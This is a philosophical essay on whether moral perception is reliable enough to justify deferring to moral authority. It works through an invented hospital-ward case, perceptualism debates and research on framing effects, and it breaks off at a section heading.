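# Whether moral perception is reliable enough to ground moral authority

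## What moral perception and moral authority are

Moral perception is the experience of a particular situation as wrong, kind, unfair and so on, without conscious inference. Someone has moral authority when their standing makes it appropriate for others to defer to them on moral questions. Philosophers mostly study moral perception as part of the theory of knowledge and authority as part of the theory of politics and law, but in ordinary life people don't separate them. Someone who sees at once that an act is cruel often expects others to take their word for it. Whether others should do so depends partly on how often such perceptions are correct.

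An invented case helps keep the terms apart. On a hospital ward, staff tie confused patients to their chairs at mealtimes with a cloth band round the waist. Three people look at the same bands and the same patients but see different things. A nurse who has worked there for twenty years sees routine care, while a new nurse sees cruelty. The manager, who is short of staff, sees a sensible arrangement, since two people can feed a whole room if nobody wanders off.

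### Perception, intuition and judgment

A dog in the corridor could see the bands too. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, uses this sort of comparison to separate seeing a deed that is wrong, which takes only eyesight and a wrong deed, from seeing its wrongness. His own example is a man slashing the tyres of someone else's car. Anyone can watch the slashing. To see a wrong in it, the onlooker must know whose car it is and have some grasp of what it means to destroy another person's property. On the ward, the matching background knowledge might be that the patient never agreed to the band and cannot work out why he is unable to stand up. The impression itself can be strong, like revulsion, or only a faint sense that the deed does not fit the setting. (Philosophers dispute whether the wrongness is literally part of what the nurse perceives or whether, as Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts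 about Moral Perception*, argues, a quick and unnoticed step of thought supplies it.)

The veteran is harder to classify because "She sees routine care" could describe either of two states that look the same from the outside. The scene might strike her as kind, which is a moral perception with a favourable verdict, or nothing moral might strike her at all.

Moral perception can also mean noticing the features of a situation that matter morally, whether or not one experiences anything as right or wrong. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, call this "attentional" moral perception and contrast it with the "contentful" kind, in which the experience itself represents something as wrong. They call the morally relevant features "moral difference-makers". A wince is one when somebody's act caused the pain. The colour of a traffic light is one when a car has just hit a pedestrian,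 but hardly ever otherwise. They borrow an example from Lawrence Blum, in which John and Joan sit on a subway train while a woman stands nearby holding two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable and so knows to offer her seat. Blum (1994), in *Moral Perception and Particularity*, counts the difference between people who notice such things and people who miss them among the most important moral differences, because good principles and skill in deliberation do little for someone who never notices that a situation calls for them.

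Suppose one patient on the ward plucks at his knot all through the meal, and another broke her hip last spring when she got up unaided. The new nurse notices the plucking but doesn't know about the hip. The veteran watches the woman who broke her hip but has long since stopped noticing the plucking. Each sees something that matters and misses something else that does. So a person can have a vivid impression of cruelty based on only half the relevant features, or notice all of them without having that impression.

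Noticing also involves more than collecting details. *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk, 2023) draws on a story by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch about a mother-in-law who finds her son's wife vulgar and juvenile. The older woman suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and comes to see the younger one as refreshingly simple and youthful. Murdoch allows that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died in the meantime, so the change cannot be in her behaviour. The veteran nurse could likewise come to see the ward differently without learning any new facts about it.

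Suppose the new nurse describes the mealtimes to her brother over the phone, and it immediately seems to him that tying people up like that is wrong. He has a moral intuition, meaning that a moral claim seems true to him without his having inferred it from other beliefs. It is not a moral perception, because he has perceived nothing on the ward. Intuitions can also concern imagined cases, such as the runaway trolleys that philosophers discuss. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry of July 2026, Bedke sets out the common view that such seemings are not beliefs and can be mistaken. A stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, the manager might feel that the bands are wrong but, after thinking about broken hips, conclude that they are not.

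His conclusion is a moral judgment: a verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad, however he reached it. A judgment may come straight from a perception, or from a month of committee meetings. Psychologists have used the term for several different things, and Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts them into four classes, all of which turn up on the ward:

- Evaluations: the bands are bad.
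- Norm judgments: staff may not, or may, use them.
- Wrongness judgments: tying this man down, on purpose, is morally wrong.
- Blame judgments: the nurse, or the manager, or whoever cut the budget, deserves blame for it.

People can agree on one of these classes and disagree on another. The manager may think the bands are bad but permissible, in which case he and the new nurse disagree less than they seem to. The classes also draw on different amounts of information. The earliest electrical responses in the brain that distinguish bad from good stimuli come within 300 to 600 milliseconds, which according to Malle is too soon to reflect why the agent acted. The agent's reason can change the judgment, since a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

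### What reliability is

The reliability of a process is the share of its verdicts that are correct. Errors are either false alarms (seeing a wrong where there is none) or misses (failing to see one that is there). Malle reports an experiment by Cameron and colleagues that counted both. Participants saw words for morally wrong actions and for neutral ones, and had to decide whether each word named a wrong. When they answered in under half a second, they gave false alarms on 32% of the neutral words and missed 30% of the wrongs. With up to 0.8 seconds to answer, these rates fell to 10% and 12%. If the two kinds of word were equally common, reliability rose from 69% to 89%.

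In general, let *p* be the share of situations that really are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

reliability = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The formula shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 acts on a ward are wrong, and a nurse has the error rates of the slower condition. She catches 44 of the 50 and raises 95 false alarms, so 899 of her 1,000 verdicts are correct, or about 90%. But only 44 of her 139 alarms are right, which is fewer than one in three. A colleague who never sees anything wrong would be correct 95% of the time. Deciding whom to believe about cruelty therefore requires knowing the rates of both misses and false alarms. Those rates must also be for the kind of situation in question, because a nurse who is quick to spot pain may be poor at spotting humiliation.

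Cameron and colleagues could count errors only because someone had already classified each word as naming a wrong or a neutral act. Single words are easy to classify this way, but people on the ward disagree about whether an act is wrong.

Bedke describes a principle that the philosopher Michael Huemer calls phenomenal conservatism, which says that if something seems true to you and you believe it on that basis, your belief has some justification, though later evidence may defeat it. Your impressions don't have to be reliably linked to the moral facts, and the principle would hold even for people whom a demon was deceiving about everything. It therefore gives the veteran, the new nurse and the manager each some justification for verdicts that cannot all be true. This may be fine as a rule about what each of them may believe for now, but it gives none of them a reason to adopt a colleague's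 verdict. Other philosophers make reliability a condition of justified belief, and some condition of that kind seems hard to avoid if one person's verdict is to give others a reason to believe it.

### What a "correct" verdict could be

All this counting assumes that moral verdicts can be correct, which can be understood in at least four ways. Realists, in Bedke's sense, hold that some moral facts do not depend on the attitudes of any actual or hypothetical being, so the new nurse could be correct about the bands even if everyone else, patients included, approved of them. Constructivists hold that a verdict is correct if people would reach it, or be committed to it, by reasoning under suitable conditions, such as not knowing whether they would be the nurse or the patient. Relativists judge a verdict by the standards of a particular culture or person, so people with different standards can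 contradict each other in words and both be correct, though someone can still misapply their own standards. Expressivists hold that moral judgments primarily express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than report facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* treats moral knowledge as incompatible with the view that moral claims have no truth value, but expressivists can still speak of error, for example by calling an attitude mistaken if its holder would drop it on becoming better informed and more impartial. Calling those changes improvements also expresses an attitude. On all four views, it makes sense to ask how often a process gets things right, but the standard for "right" differs, so the answer may too.

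### Three things called moral authority

People who say someone has moral authority may mean that she is worth believing. Philosophers call this theoretical authority, and the usual example is a doctor, whose diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe it. If the new nurse had this authority on how to treat confused patients, her saying that the bands are cruel would give the manager a strong reason to believe it, even before he understood why they are.

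They may instead mean that others owe her compliance. This is practical authority, in which her directive is itself a reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) gives the example of a state that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and so imposes a duty to keep to it. It also describes a workplace manager whose authority is limited. His instruction can require an employee to set aside the thought that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the thought that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. If the ward manager's authority is limited in this way, he can decide who serves lunch, but the new nurse's objection to the bands still stands.

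Or they may mean that she is entitled to decide for others. A court might appoint a patient's daughter to make decisions about his care. She may then decide whether staff tie him to a chair, even if nobody thinks her especially wise. Her father, who is too confused to follow an instruction, has no duty to obey her. The closest concept in political philosophy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the liberty to rule, the status of being justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey.

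One person can have any of these without the others, and theories differ over what could ground each. All three also differ from merely being obeyed. If the younger staff copy the veteran because they assume she knows best, she has influence over them whether or not she should.

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because someone else holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. When the new nurse says "watch his hands", the manager defers to her if he sees nothing in the hands but takes the bands off because she says they are cruel. If he instead watches the man pluck at his knot and comes to see the cruelty for himself, he has not deferred, and she has improved his moral perception in the wider sense.

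### The argument in four steps

An agent whose moral perception might give it moral authority can be a person, a profession, a church or an AI system.

1. Moral perception tracks what is right.
2. Some agent's moral perception tracks it better than other people's does.
3. The other people can tell which agent that is.
4. So they should defer to that agent.

For a person's moral perception to track what is right, her impressions have to change when the morally relevant facts change, and the link between the two has to be more than luck. A nurse who finds everything on the ward cruel will be correct about the bands if they are cruel, but her perception isn't tracking cruelty, because she would have said the same of a blanket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes one defence that bases the link on the premise that nothing can differ morally without also differing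 in some natural respect, such as who is in pain. On this view, a person who responds to the natural difference is not right by accident. It also matters which kinds of wrongness the claim covers. Audi, who defends moral perception, does not think that every kind is perceptible, and he gives plagiarism as an exception.

The second claim, that some people perceive moral matters better than others, is independent of the first. Everyone might perceive them well but equally well, in which case nobody would have grounds to defer to anyone else. Or everyone might perceive them badly, with one person the least bad. The second claim requires real and lasting differences between people on the questions where deference is at stake. Vance and Werner think it plausible that a moral expert must be unusually good at picking up subtle signs of what matters morally, and that this ability comes in degrees.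 They do not claim that the ability is enough to make someone an expert. The veteran might read pain in a face better than anyone else in the building and still weigh it badly against the risk of a fall.

To tell who the better moral perceiver is, other people need a mark of reliability that they can recognise with the perception they already have. The manager cannot simply check the new nurse's verdicts against his own impressions, since deferring to her would mean giving those up. He has to use something else, perhaps her years of service, her record in cases that later became clear, or the fact that she gains nothing from the arrangement. Whatever he uses has to correlate with moral reliability, and he needs some reason to think that it does.

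The conclusion needs a premise missing from the list, that people ought to accept the verdicts of an agent they know to be more reliable. Few would object to that premise for weather forecasts, but for morality Vance and Werner list it as a separate open question whether deferring would be acceptable, morally or as a way of forming beliefs, even if experts existed and others could identify them. Deferring can also mean believing the agent, obeying it, or letting it decide for others, and greater reliability bears most directly on belief. Concluding that the nurses must do as the agent says requires a further reason why being right about cruelty entitles anyone to obedience. If the conclusion is that the agent may decide for the patients, it requires a reason why the patients' own say does not settle the matter.

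## How seeing an event becomes seeing it as wrong

Whether moral perception tracks what is right depends on how the new nurse gets from the light reaching her eyes to seeing the bands as cruel. The light alone doesn't show that the man never agreed to the band, so she has to add something herself, and what she adds can mislead her.

### From light to verdict

Roughly, the process runs like this, though the brain may not keep the stages apart:

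1. She sees colours, shapes, depth and motion, such as a white strip across a dark jumper and something moving beside it.
2. She recognises a man, a chair, a cloth band and a hand pulling at a knot.
3. She takes in who has done what to whom, and that it distresses him.
4. The scene strikes her as cruel.
5. She judges that the staff are acting wrongly.

Background belief can enter as early as the second stage. A visitor who believes the band is there to stop the man sliding off his chair will see staff helping him to sit up. Training affects where the nurse looks, and so whether she notices the hand at all. Emotion could be part of the impression at the fourth stage, or come earlier and affect how the observer sees everything else in the room. The manager's second thoughts about broken hips belong to the fifth stage.

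Philosophers disagree about what counts as perception. On a thin view, people strictly see only colours, shapes, depth and motion, and the rest is thought. On a richer view, they also see that something is a car or a pine tree, or that one event caused another. Someone who holds the richer view has less reason to doubt that people can see cruelty too.

Experiments show that the third and fourth stages can be very fast. In *Moral Thin-Slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2022) showed people pictures of social interactions for less than a tenth of a second, and the viewers reliably picked out the moral transgressions. Across four studies, they traced this ability to two things that viewers pick up quickly and independently of each other: who acted on whom, and how harmful the act was. These don't include consent, ownership or purpose, so someone who saw Malle's father with the sea urchin spines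 for a tenth of a second might well take him for an attacker.

In their working paper, De Freitas and Hafri wrote that snap moral judgments "can be surprisingly accurate". In the published version of *Moral Thin-Slicing* (2024), they wrote instead that these judgments are surprisingly consistent with those people make when they can look for as long as they like. The later wording is safer because someone who misreads a scene at a glance may still misread it after a full minute, so agreement between the two judgments doesn't show that either is accurate.

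Other experiments test whether moral content gets priority even before people are fully aware of it. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed moral and non-moral words, masked so that people could only just see them, and asked whether each string of letters was a word. The two sets were matched for length and how common the words are. In three experiments, participants correctly identified the moral words more often than the non-moral ones. Gantman and Van Bavel suggested that moral values may shape what people become aware of.

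The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replied that the effect reflects memory. Moral words are related in meaning, so reading one makes the next easier to retrieve, whereas the other words were unrelated and lacked this advantage. If Firestone and Scholl are right, a list of clothing words should "pop out" just as well, and the result is not evidence of anything special about morality or vision.

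Recent brain recordings also suggest that people detect wrongdoing automatically. *Automatic detection of moral information* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the visual mismatch response, an electrical signal that marks the brain's automatic detection of a change in what the eyes are seeing. Only immoral stimuli produced an early response, and its size did not depend on whether the stimuli mattered for the participants' task. But an early reaction to anything nasty would produce much the same readings, because immoral scenes tend to differ from other scenes in more than their morality. In *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification*, for instance, the immoral episodes also seemed more negative or unusual than the neutral ones, so either difference could have produced the effect.

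Even the brief-glance result, the strongest of these findings for moral perception, doesn't settle whether the moral judgment is part of perception, because an unconscious inference could be just as quick.

### Perceptualism, and Audi's version of it

Perceptualists hold that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without any inference. On this view, if you came home to find a stranger hurting an old man for fun, your belief that this is wrong would have the same kind of support as your belief that there is a cat on the mat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that the thesis covers only some moral beliefs, so others may come from reasoning. New information can also undermine this support. Someone who sees a father hug his child and finds it good may change their mind on learning that the father has a conviction for incest.

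Audi starts from the point that a wrong act is always wrong because of some other feature, such as being a lie, a stabbing, or a broken promise. He calls such features the base properties of the wrong. People see the wrong by seeing its base properties, a bit like greeting a friend by raising a hand.

Seeing the base properties can't be enough for moral perception, because a dog can see them too. Audi says the onlooker must also have a felt sense of wrongness, which responds to the base properties and is "integrated" with the sight of them. In one of his examples, families queue for food, one box each, and a family smaller than the others gets a larger box. An onlooker who perceives the injustice sees the boxes and senses that something is unfair because of them. The felt sense may be emotional but need not be.

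The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that adding outrage to the sight of a stabbing does not amount to an experience of wrongness. Audi answers that his account does not merely add the feeling to the sight, since the feeling must also reflect its connection with the features that make the act wrong. He calls this "integration." The requirement excludes someone who watches a stabbing while feeling outraged about something else, but it is unclear whether "integration" explains how the feeling comes to reflect that connection or only names it.

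Audi calls the resulting belief non-inferential, meaning that it does not rest on premises the nurse must also be justified in believing. Her brain may still do any amount of processing to produce it. She may not even need the concept of injustice. Audi thinks a small child could feel that something is off when a feverish boy gets medicine and an equally feverish girl doesn't, and that such feelings might help the child acquire the concept later.

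He also allows for mistakes. An onlooker might mistake two friends' planned, vigorous argument for intimidation. Someone can also fail to notice a wrong at first, as when he watches a domineering man squeeze a smaller man's hand until it reddens and realises only afterwards what he saw.

### The case for perceptualism

Perceptualism is attractive partly because it needs no special faculty to explain moral knowledge. People could know that an act is wrong in the way they know that a cat is on the mat. Rival theories can claim some of the same advantages, so this is mostly a reason to keep considering perceptualism rather than to prefer it.

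The philosopher Sarah McGrath appeals to the role of experience in moral thinking. She argues that much of the evidence for general moral principles consists of verdicts on particular cases, although philosophers often describe themselves as judging cases by those principles. Someone who advises a friend to leave her boyfriend is more likely to draw on relationships he has seen go wrong than on a theory of relationships. This is a good case for the importance of experience, but experience could matter by training people's intuitions or emotions rather than their perception.

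The argument from phenomenal contrast is more ambitious. It starts from two experiences that feel different and concludes with the best explanation of the difference. Susanna Siegel, a philosopher of perception, applies it to causation. In one scene, a silhouette behind a screen bumps into another, which rolls away. In the other scene, the second silhouette starts to move whenever the first does and always keeps its distance. The two scenes feel different to watch, and Siegel's explanation is that the viewer's experience represents one thing as causing another only in the first.

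Preston Werner imagines two people watching a father hug his child. One is warmed by the hug, while the other, whose capacity for empathy is impaired, feels nothing. Werner concludes that only the first person's experience represents the hug's goodness. But the obvious difference between the two people is emotional, and that could explain the contrast even if neither of them sees goodness.

Väyrynen offers another explanation, using two wine experts. Greg tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine because of them, while Michael says that he can taste the fineness itself. Väyrynen doubts that Michael tastes a property that Greg misses. He thinks it more likely that Michael has made the step from those qualities to "fine" so often that he no longer notices it. Everyone in this debate already accepts that people have beliefs and make quick transitions between them, so Väyrynen's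 explanation assumes less than Werner's. That is an advantage, but it does not show that the nurse's impression of cruelty arises in the same way.

### Objections

Perception seems to require that the thing perceived affects the perceiver, but wrongness does not obviously affect anything. Justin McBrayer, who defends moral perception, answers this objection separately for three theories of what wrongness is.

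- If wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless pain, it has effects like any other natural property.
- If it resembles colour, then other features of the act produce the experience, just as other features of a brown chair make it look brown, and the viewer still learns something true.
- If it is neither, the link between moral and natural differences, described earlier, still makes a correct impression more than luck.

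Audi makes a similar point about a traveller who recognises a woman called Rosaria at an airport. Colours and shapes cause the recognition, but the traveller still recognises Rosaria.

These replies seem good enough to show that moral perception is possible, but they don't show that any particular person responds to the right features. For example, if a nurse's sense of cruelty responded to raised voices, it would have a strong causal connection to raised voices but not necessarily to cruelty.

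Another objection is that wrongness has no look. A slap, a lie and a theft have nothing visible in common. McBrayer replies that danger has no single look either, since a rattlesnake doesn't resemble a loaded gun, but people can apparently see that both are dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply incomplete, because the strongest form of the objection concerns what it is like to see wrongness, and McBrayer does not describe that. Audi grants that there is no picture of wrongness, but points out that nobody expects hearing a lie to involve a picture.

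McGrath concedes more, allowing that the experience itself may contain nothing moral. In her view, you still perceive that an act is wrong if the experience immediately prompts that belief and training has made this response reliable, as when you hear a kicked dog whimper. This avoids the objection, but it places the moral part in the belief that follows the experience, which brings her view close to Väyrynen's.

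David Faraci objects that moral perception depends on prior moral knowledge. Norm can see that Vera is angry because he sees her scowl and knows what scowls indicate. Likewise, Faraci argues, the onlooker can see that the father's hug is good only if she already knows that parental affection is good. If she learned that by perception too, she must have relied on some earlier moral knowledge, and the same problem arises for that knowledge. If she knew it without perception, her moral knowledge doesn't begin with perception. Werner replies that Faraci demands too much. People know a chair when they see one, though hardly anyone could state the theory of chairs that lets them recognise it. He thinks the perceiver needs stored information that reliably takes her from what she sees to the verdict, whether or not she believes it or could put it into words. This reply succeeds only if the stored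 information is in fact reliable.

### Inference, intuition and emotion as rivals

McGrath argues for perceptualism by elimination. In her example, which Wodak (2019) uses in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, you are walking through a supermarket car park when a frustrated adult hits a child across the face. You know that the adult acted wrongly. McGrath says you know this either by perception or by inference, and she rules out inference.

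McGrath argues against a simple model on which you reason from two premises, that the adult did a certain thing and that anyone who does that thing acts wrongly. Her opponents can explain why it doesn't feel as though you reasoned by saying that the reasoning was unconscious. The second premise is harder to defend, because it has to give a non-moral condition that guarantees wrongness, you have to know it at least as well as you know the verdict, and your belief in the verdict has to rest on it. Few people could state such a condition. Weakening the premise to "most cases of hitting a child are wrong" doesn't help, in McGrath's view, because that is a statistical claim. You could know it only from having observed wrongful cases, so you would already have moral knowledge by perception.

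Wodak replies with the sentence "this sentence are ungrammatical". You know at once that something is off, plausibly by applying a rule of grammar that you might struggle to state accurately. If people can use grammatical rules that they cannot state, they may be able to do the same with moral rules. He adds that the rule can have exceptions and need not be statistical. "Birds fly" is sensible to reason from despite penguins, and it doesn't mean that most birds fly. "Hitting children is wrong" could work in the same way, and people might know it by reasoning rather than by counting cases.

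The grammar example seems enough to leave inference open as a possible explanation. It does not establish that inference occurs in the car park, and Wodak doesn't claim that it does. He is sympathetic to the idea that some moral knowledge is perceptual, and he separates the question of whether unconscious inference helps to produce a perception from the question of whether the resulting belief is justified by the premises of that inference. A perceptualist could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

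He then introduces intuition, a rival to perception that McGrath's argument leaves out. If you only imagine the adult hitting the child, you still know that the act would be wrong, even though you have seen nothing. Intuition can explain this knowledge in both cases, because an act can seem wrong whether it is real or imagined. The new nurse's brother also has to imagine the mealtimes, because he has only her description of them.

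A perceptualist can answer that her thesis covers only some moral beliefs. This is consistent, but she then needs a separate explanation for the brother, and a good one may also work for the nurse. Wodak thinks this gives intuition an advantage, other things being equal, because it explains both cases in the same way. The advantage is modest, because people sometimes reach similar beliefs by different routes. For example, you can know that it is raining by looking out of the window or by reading about it.

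James Hutton makes a parallel argument for emotion. His example is someone who reads a book about the brutalities of slavery, responds with strong emotion and comes to believe, with justification, that slavery is wrong. The reader perceives only words on a page. Hutton prefers emotion to perception because it could supply the justification both in this case and when someone witnesses an injustice. It would also explain Werner's two onlookers. But an emotional account still has to explain calm moral knowledge, since plenty of people can recognise a petty theft as wrong without feeling much about it.

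The choice between these theories matters to someone deciding whether to trust the new nurse mainly because it determines what they need to check. If she inferred her verdict, the rule behind it may be false. If her verdict was an emotional response, something other than the bands may have caused it, such as a bad night or a dislike of the manager. Perception and intuition can go wrong in the same ways when beliefs or feelings shape how things seem.

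### When beliefs shape what people see

Philosophers use the term cognitive penetration for cases in which beliefs, desires or fears change perceptual experience itself. Suppose you learn to recognise a plant called Queen Anne's lace, and after a few weeks it stands out from the plants around it. If this is cognitive penetration, what you learned has changed how the plant looks to you. The alternative is that the plant looks the same as before, and you now quickly form a belief about what it is.

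Perceptualists have found the idea of cognitive penetration useful because it could explain how people come to see an event as wrong. On this account, people pick up moral beliefs from those around them, and these beliefs change their perception until cruelty stands out to them. However, the evidence for cognitive penetration is weak. Firestone and Scholl (2016) reviewed the experiments and concluded that poor methods or other psychological effects, such as shifts in attention, could explain the supposed cases. Perceptual learning seems to be real, but according to the philosopher Kevin Connolly it comes with changes in the brain's perceptual systems, which one would not expect if new beliefs were the cause.

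Audi leaves the matter open. He points out that someone who knows she is looking at a Leonardo may look harder and so see more, with no change in how any given brushstroke appears. He thinks beliefs can sharpen moral perception in a similar way, but can also bias it.

Siegel argues that bias can weaken the support an experience gives to a belief, and she calls this epistemic downgrade. Suppose Jill fears, before she sees Jack, that he is angry with her. When they meet, her fear makes his face look angry to her, and she concludes that he is angry. Because her fear helped produce what she saw, his face was not an independent check on her suspicion. Prejudice can have the same effect. A person who believes that anyone in a hoodie carries a knife might see a knife when a young man takes out his phone, and then count the sight as further evidence about people in hoodies. On a hospital ward, a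 manager who thinks agency nurses are rough might see roughness in the way one of them ties a band, but not in the same movement by a veteran nurse.

Under Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, Jill's belief about Jack would still have some justification until she learns that her fear affected how he looked to her. Her fear influences what she sees without being part of her evidence, just as sunglasses do. That may excuse Jill for holding the belief, but other people don't have to take her word about Jack.

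The problem remains even if Firestone and Scholl are right. A prejudice that doesn't change how things look can still direct attention. If the manager watches only the agency nurses, he will see their rough movements and miss the veteran's, even though everything he sees is real.

Werner distinguishes beliefs that alter an experience as it happens from beliefs that have trained perception over a long time. He regards only the first kind as a problem for moral perception. Birdwatchers do become skilled through training, and John McDowell compares moral sensitivity to that sort of expertise. But a birdwatcher who learned from a bad field guide will misidentify birds with ease, so whether training harms perception depends on what it taught.

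Calling the process perception does not show that it is accurate. Audi uses "perceive" as a success word, so by definition nobody can perceive a wrong that isn't there. But someone who only seems to see a wrong may be just as sure of it, and the definition doesn't help them tell the difference. McGrath counts a moral belief as perceptually justified when the perceiver's trained responses reliably track the moral facts, so somebody has to establish that reliability before they can claim the justification. People have good reason to trust eyesight largely because they can check it, for example by reaching for a cup or measuring a stick. Nobody can check cruelty by touching or measuring it, so moral perception needs some other test of accuracy.

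## Testing moral judgment for consistency

An observer can catch some moral errors without knowing which verdicts are correct. Suppose the new nurse's brother hears about the mealtimes on Monday and says the bands are wrong. On Tuesday a friend gives him the same facts in a different order, and he says the bands are fine. Nothing on the ward has changed, so even a listener with no opinion about the bands can tell that at least one of his verdicts is mistaken.

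The test requires people to agree about what is irrelevant, which is easier than agreeing about what is wrong. The manager and the new nurse can both accept that the order in which someone lists the facts doesn't affect whether the bands are cruel. The test also works under each of the four views of what a correct verdict is. A relativist, for instance, judges the brother by his own standards, and those standards cannot both permit and forbid the same practice in the same circumstances.

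A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or order alone, when nothing morally relevant has changed. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72% of participants favoured the first programme when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths.

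The two versions may not be quite equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the two groups were judging different options. Researchers have to check this case by case. It is less of a problem for order effects, because everyone reads the same text and only the sequence differs. An earlier case may remind a reader of something that matters in the next one, but then the verdict without the reminder was mistaken, so the test has still found an error.

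### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. Perceptualism makes a similar claim about beliefs that come from experience, so the argument threatens it too. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

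1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.
2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that the third premise is true.
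5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

(Sinnott-Armstrong uses "intuition" for a belief rather than for a claim's seeming true. The experiments record only people's answers, so they cannot separate the two.)

Under the first premise, an intuition is like a reading from a thermometer that you ought to know is faulty. You may believe it only if you have something else to back it up. The second premise connects inconsistency with error, and the third is a claim about experiments. The fourth is included because some philosophers think unreliability undermines a belief only if the believer could be expected to know about it.

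The conclusion is only that the new nurse's impression that the bands are cruel isn't enough by itself to justify her belief, at least where framing affects impressions of that kind. She may still be able to argue for the belief from the man's distress and his lack of consent.

Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't commit to a cut-off for how much error is too much, but he thinks a belief with a 45% chance of being false is not justified.

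### How often the frame decides the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise and disputes the second and third. Intuitions would be "subject to framing effects" whether a change of wording reversed one verdict in a thousand or nine in ten. Eyesight makes mistakes too, and hardly anyone concludes that people should stop trusting it. For the argument to work, the frame must be *likely enough* to decide the verdict. A frame decides a verdict if the person would have given an incompatible one had only the frame been different.

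She estimates this likelihood from the difference between the verdicts of two groups shown different frames. Suppose 90% of the people who see one frame call an act right, but only 20% of those who see the other do. She infers that 70% would have switched with the frame and 30% would have given the same verdict either way. She does this for the published experiments that asked for a moral judgment rather than a choice. On average, about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same, with individual results ranging from 60% to 96%. The average excludes comparisons in which framing made no significant difference, and including them would have raised it.

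Some of the lowest results are also doubtful. Three of the four results below 70% come from one study with just 25 people in each order. The fourth compares verdicts about "you" with verdicts about a character called Jim. Demaree-Cotton doesn't regard this change as morally irrelevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

She thinks 80% is probably good enough for some initial justification, which later evidence could defeat, and she expects everyday verdicts to be more reliable than this. The order in which people read cases affects some verdicts but not others. In one experiment, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one if they read that case first, but only 78% did if they had already read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. About as many people found the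 push acceptable in either order (48% and 46%). Outside morality, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, and most moral experiments use strange dilemmas in which people have neither.

This seems right about the easy cases, since no rewording is likely to persuade many people that torturing a child is fine. But people don't need a moral authority for those cases. They look for someone else's verdict when they are torn, as the manager is between the man's distress and the risk of a broken hip, and Demaree-Cotton's own explanation predicts larger framing effects in such cases.

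She herself raises another difficulty, that several frames may act on a person at once outside the laboratory. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that none did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. She answers that nobody had studied how frames combine, so they may not act independently.

Demaree-Cotton argues that intuitions can need this sort of statistical defence without resting on inference, so the need for it does not prove Sinnott-Armstrong right. The statistics support the claim "my intuition is justified", whereas the intuition itself is about the trolley. They show that nothing undermines the intuition, which is different from giving an argument for it.

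### How large the effects are

A later and much larger review, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), examined one kind of framing, the contrast between positive and negative descriptions such as lives saved and lives lost. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants. In between-subjects experiments, which showed each frame to a different group, they found an average effect of *d* = 0.50.

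The statistic *d* is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people are about evenly split on a yes-or-no question and their underlying opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.50 means that roughly 60% say yes under one frame and 40% under the other.

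But journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds a large effect, which inflates the average. McDonald and colleagues found two signs of this bias. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for it, they added 93 hypothetical results in place of those that seemed to be missing, which lowered *d* to 0.22. On the evenly split question, that is about 54% against 46%. The correction is rough because it assumes that the missing studies would make the pattern of results symmetrical.

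Nearly half of the pooled effect sizes come from the original disease problem. Demaree-Cotton leaves this problem out because it asks which programme people *favour*, which she doesn't count as a moral judgment. The other scenarios together still gave a *d* of 0.46 before the correction, so the disease problem alone doesn't explain the effect.

McDonald and colleagues say their results show that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. I don't think the size of the effect shows this.

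She found an average gap of about 20 points, and the corrected gap is less than half that. Their objection to how she interprets such gaps is stronger.

### What the gap between two groups can hide

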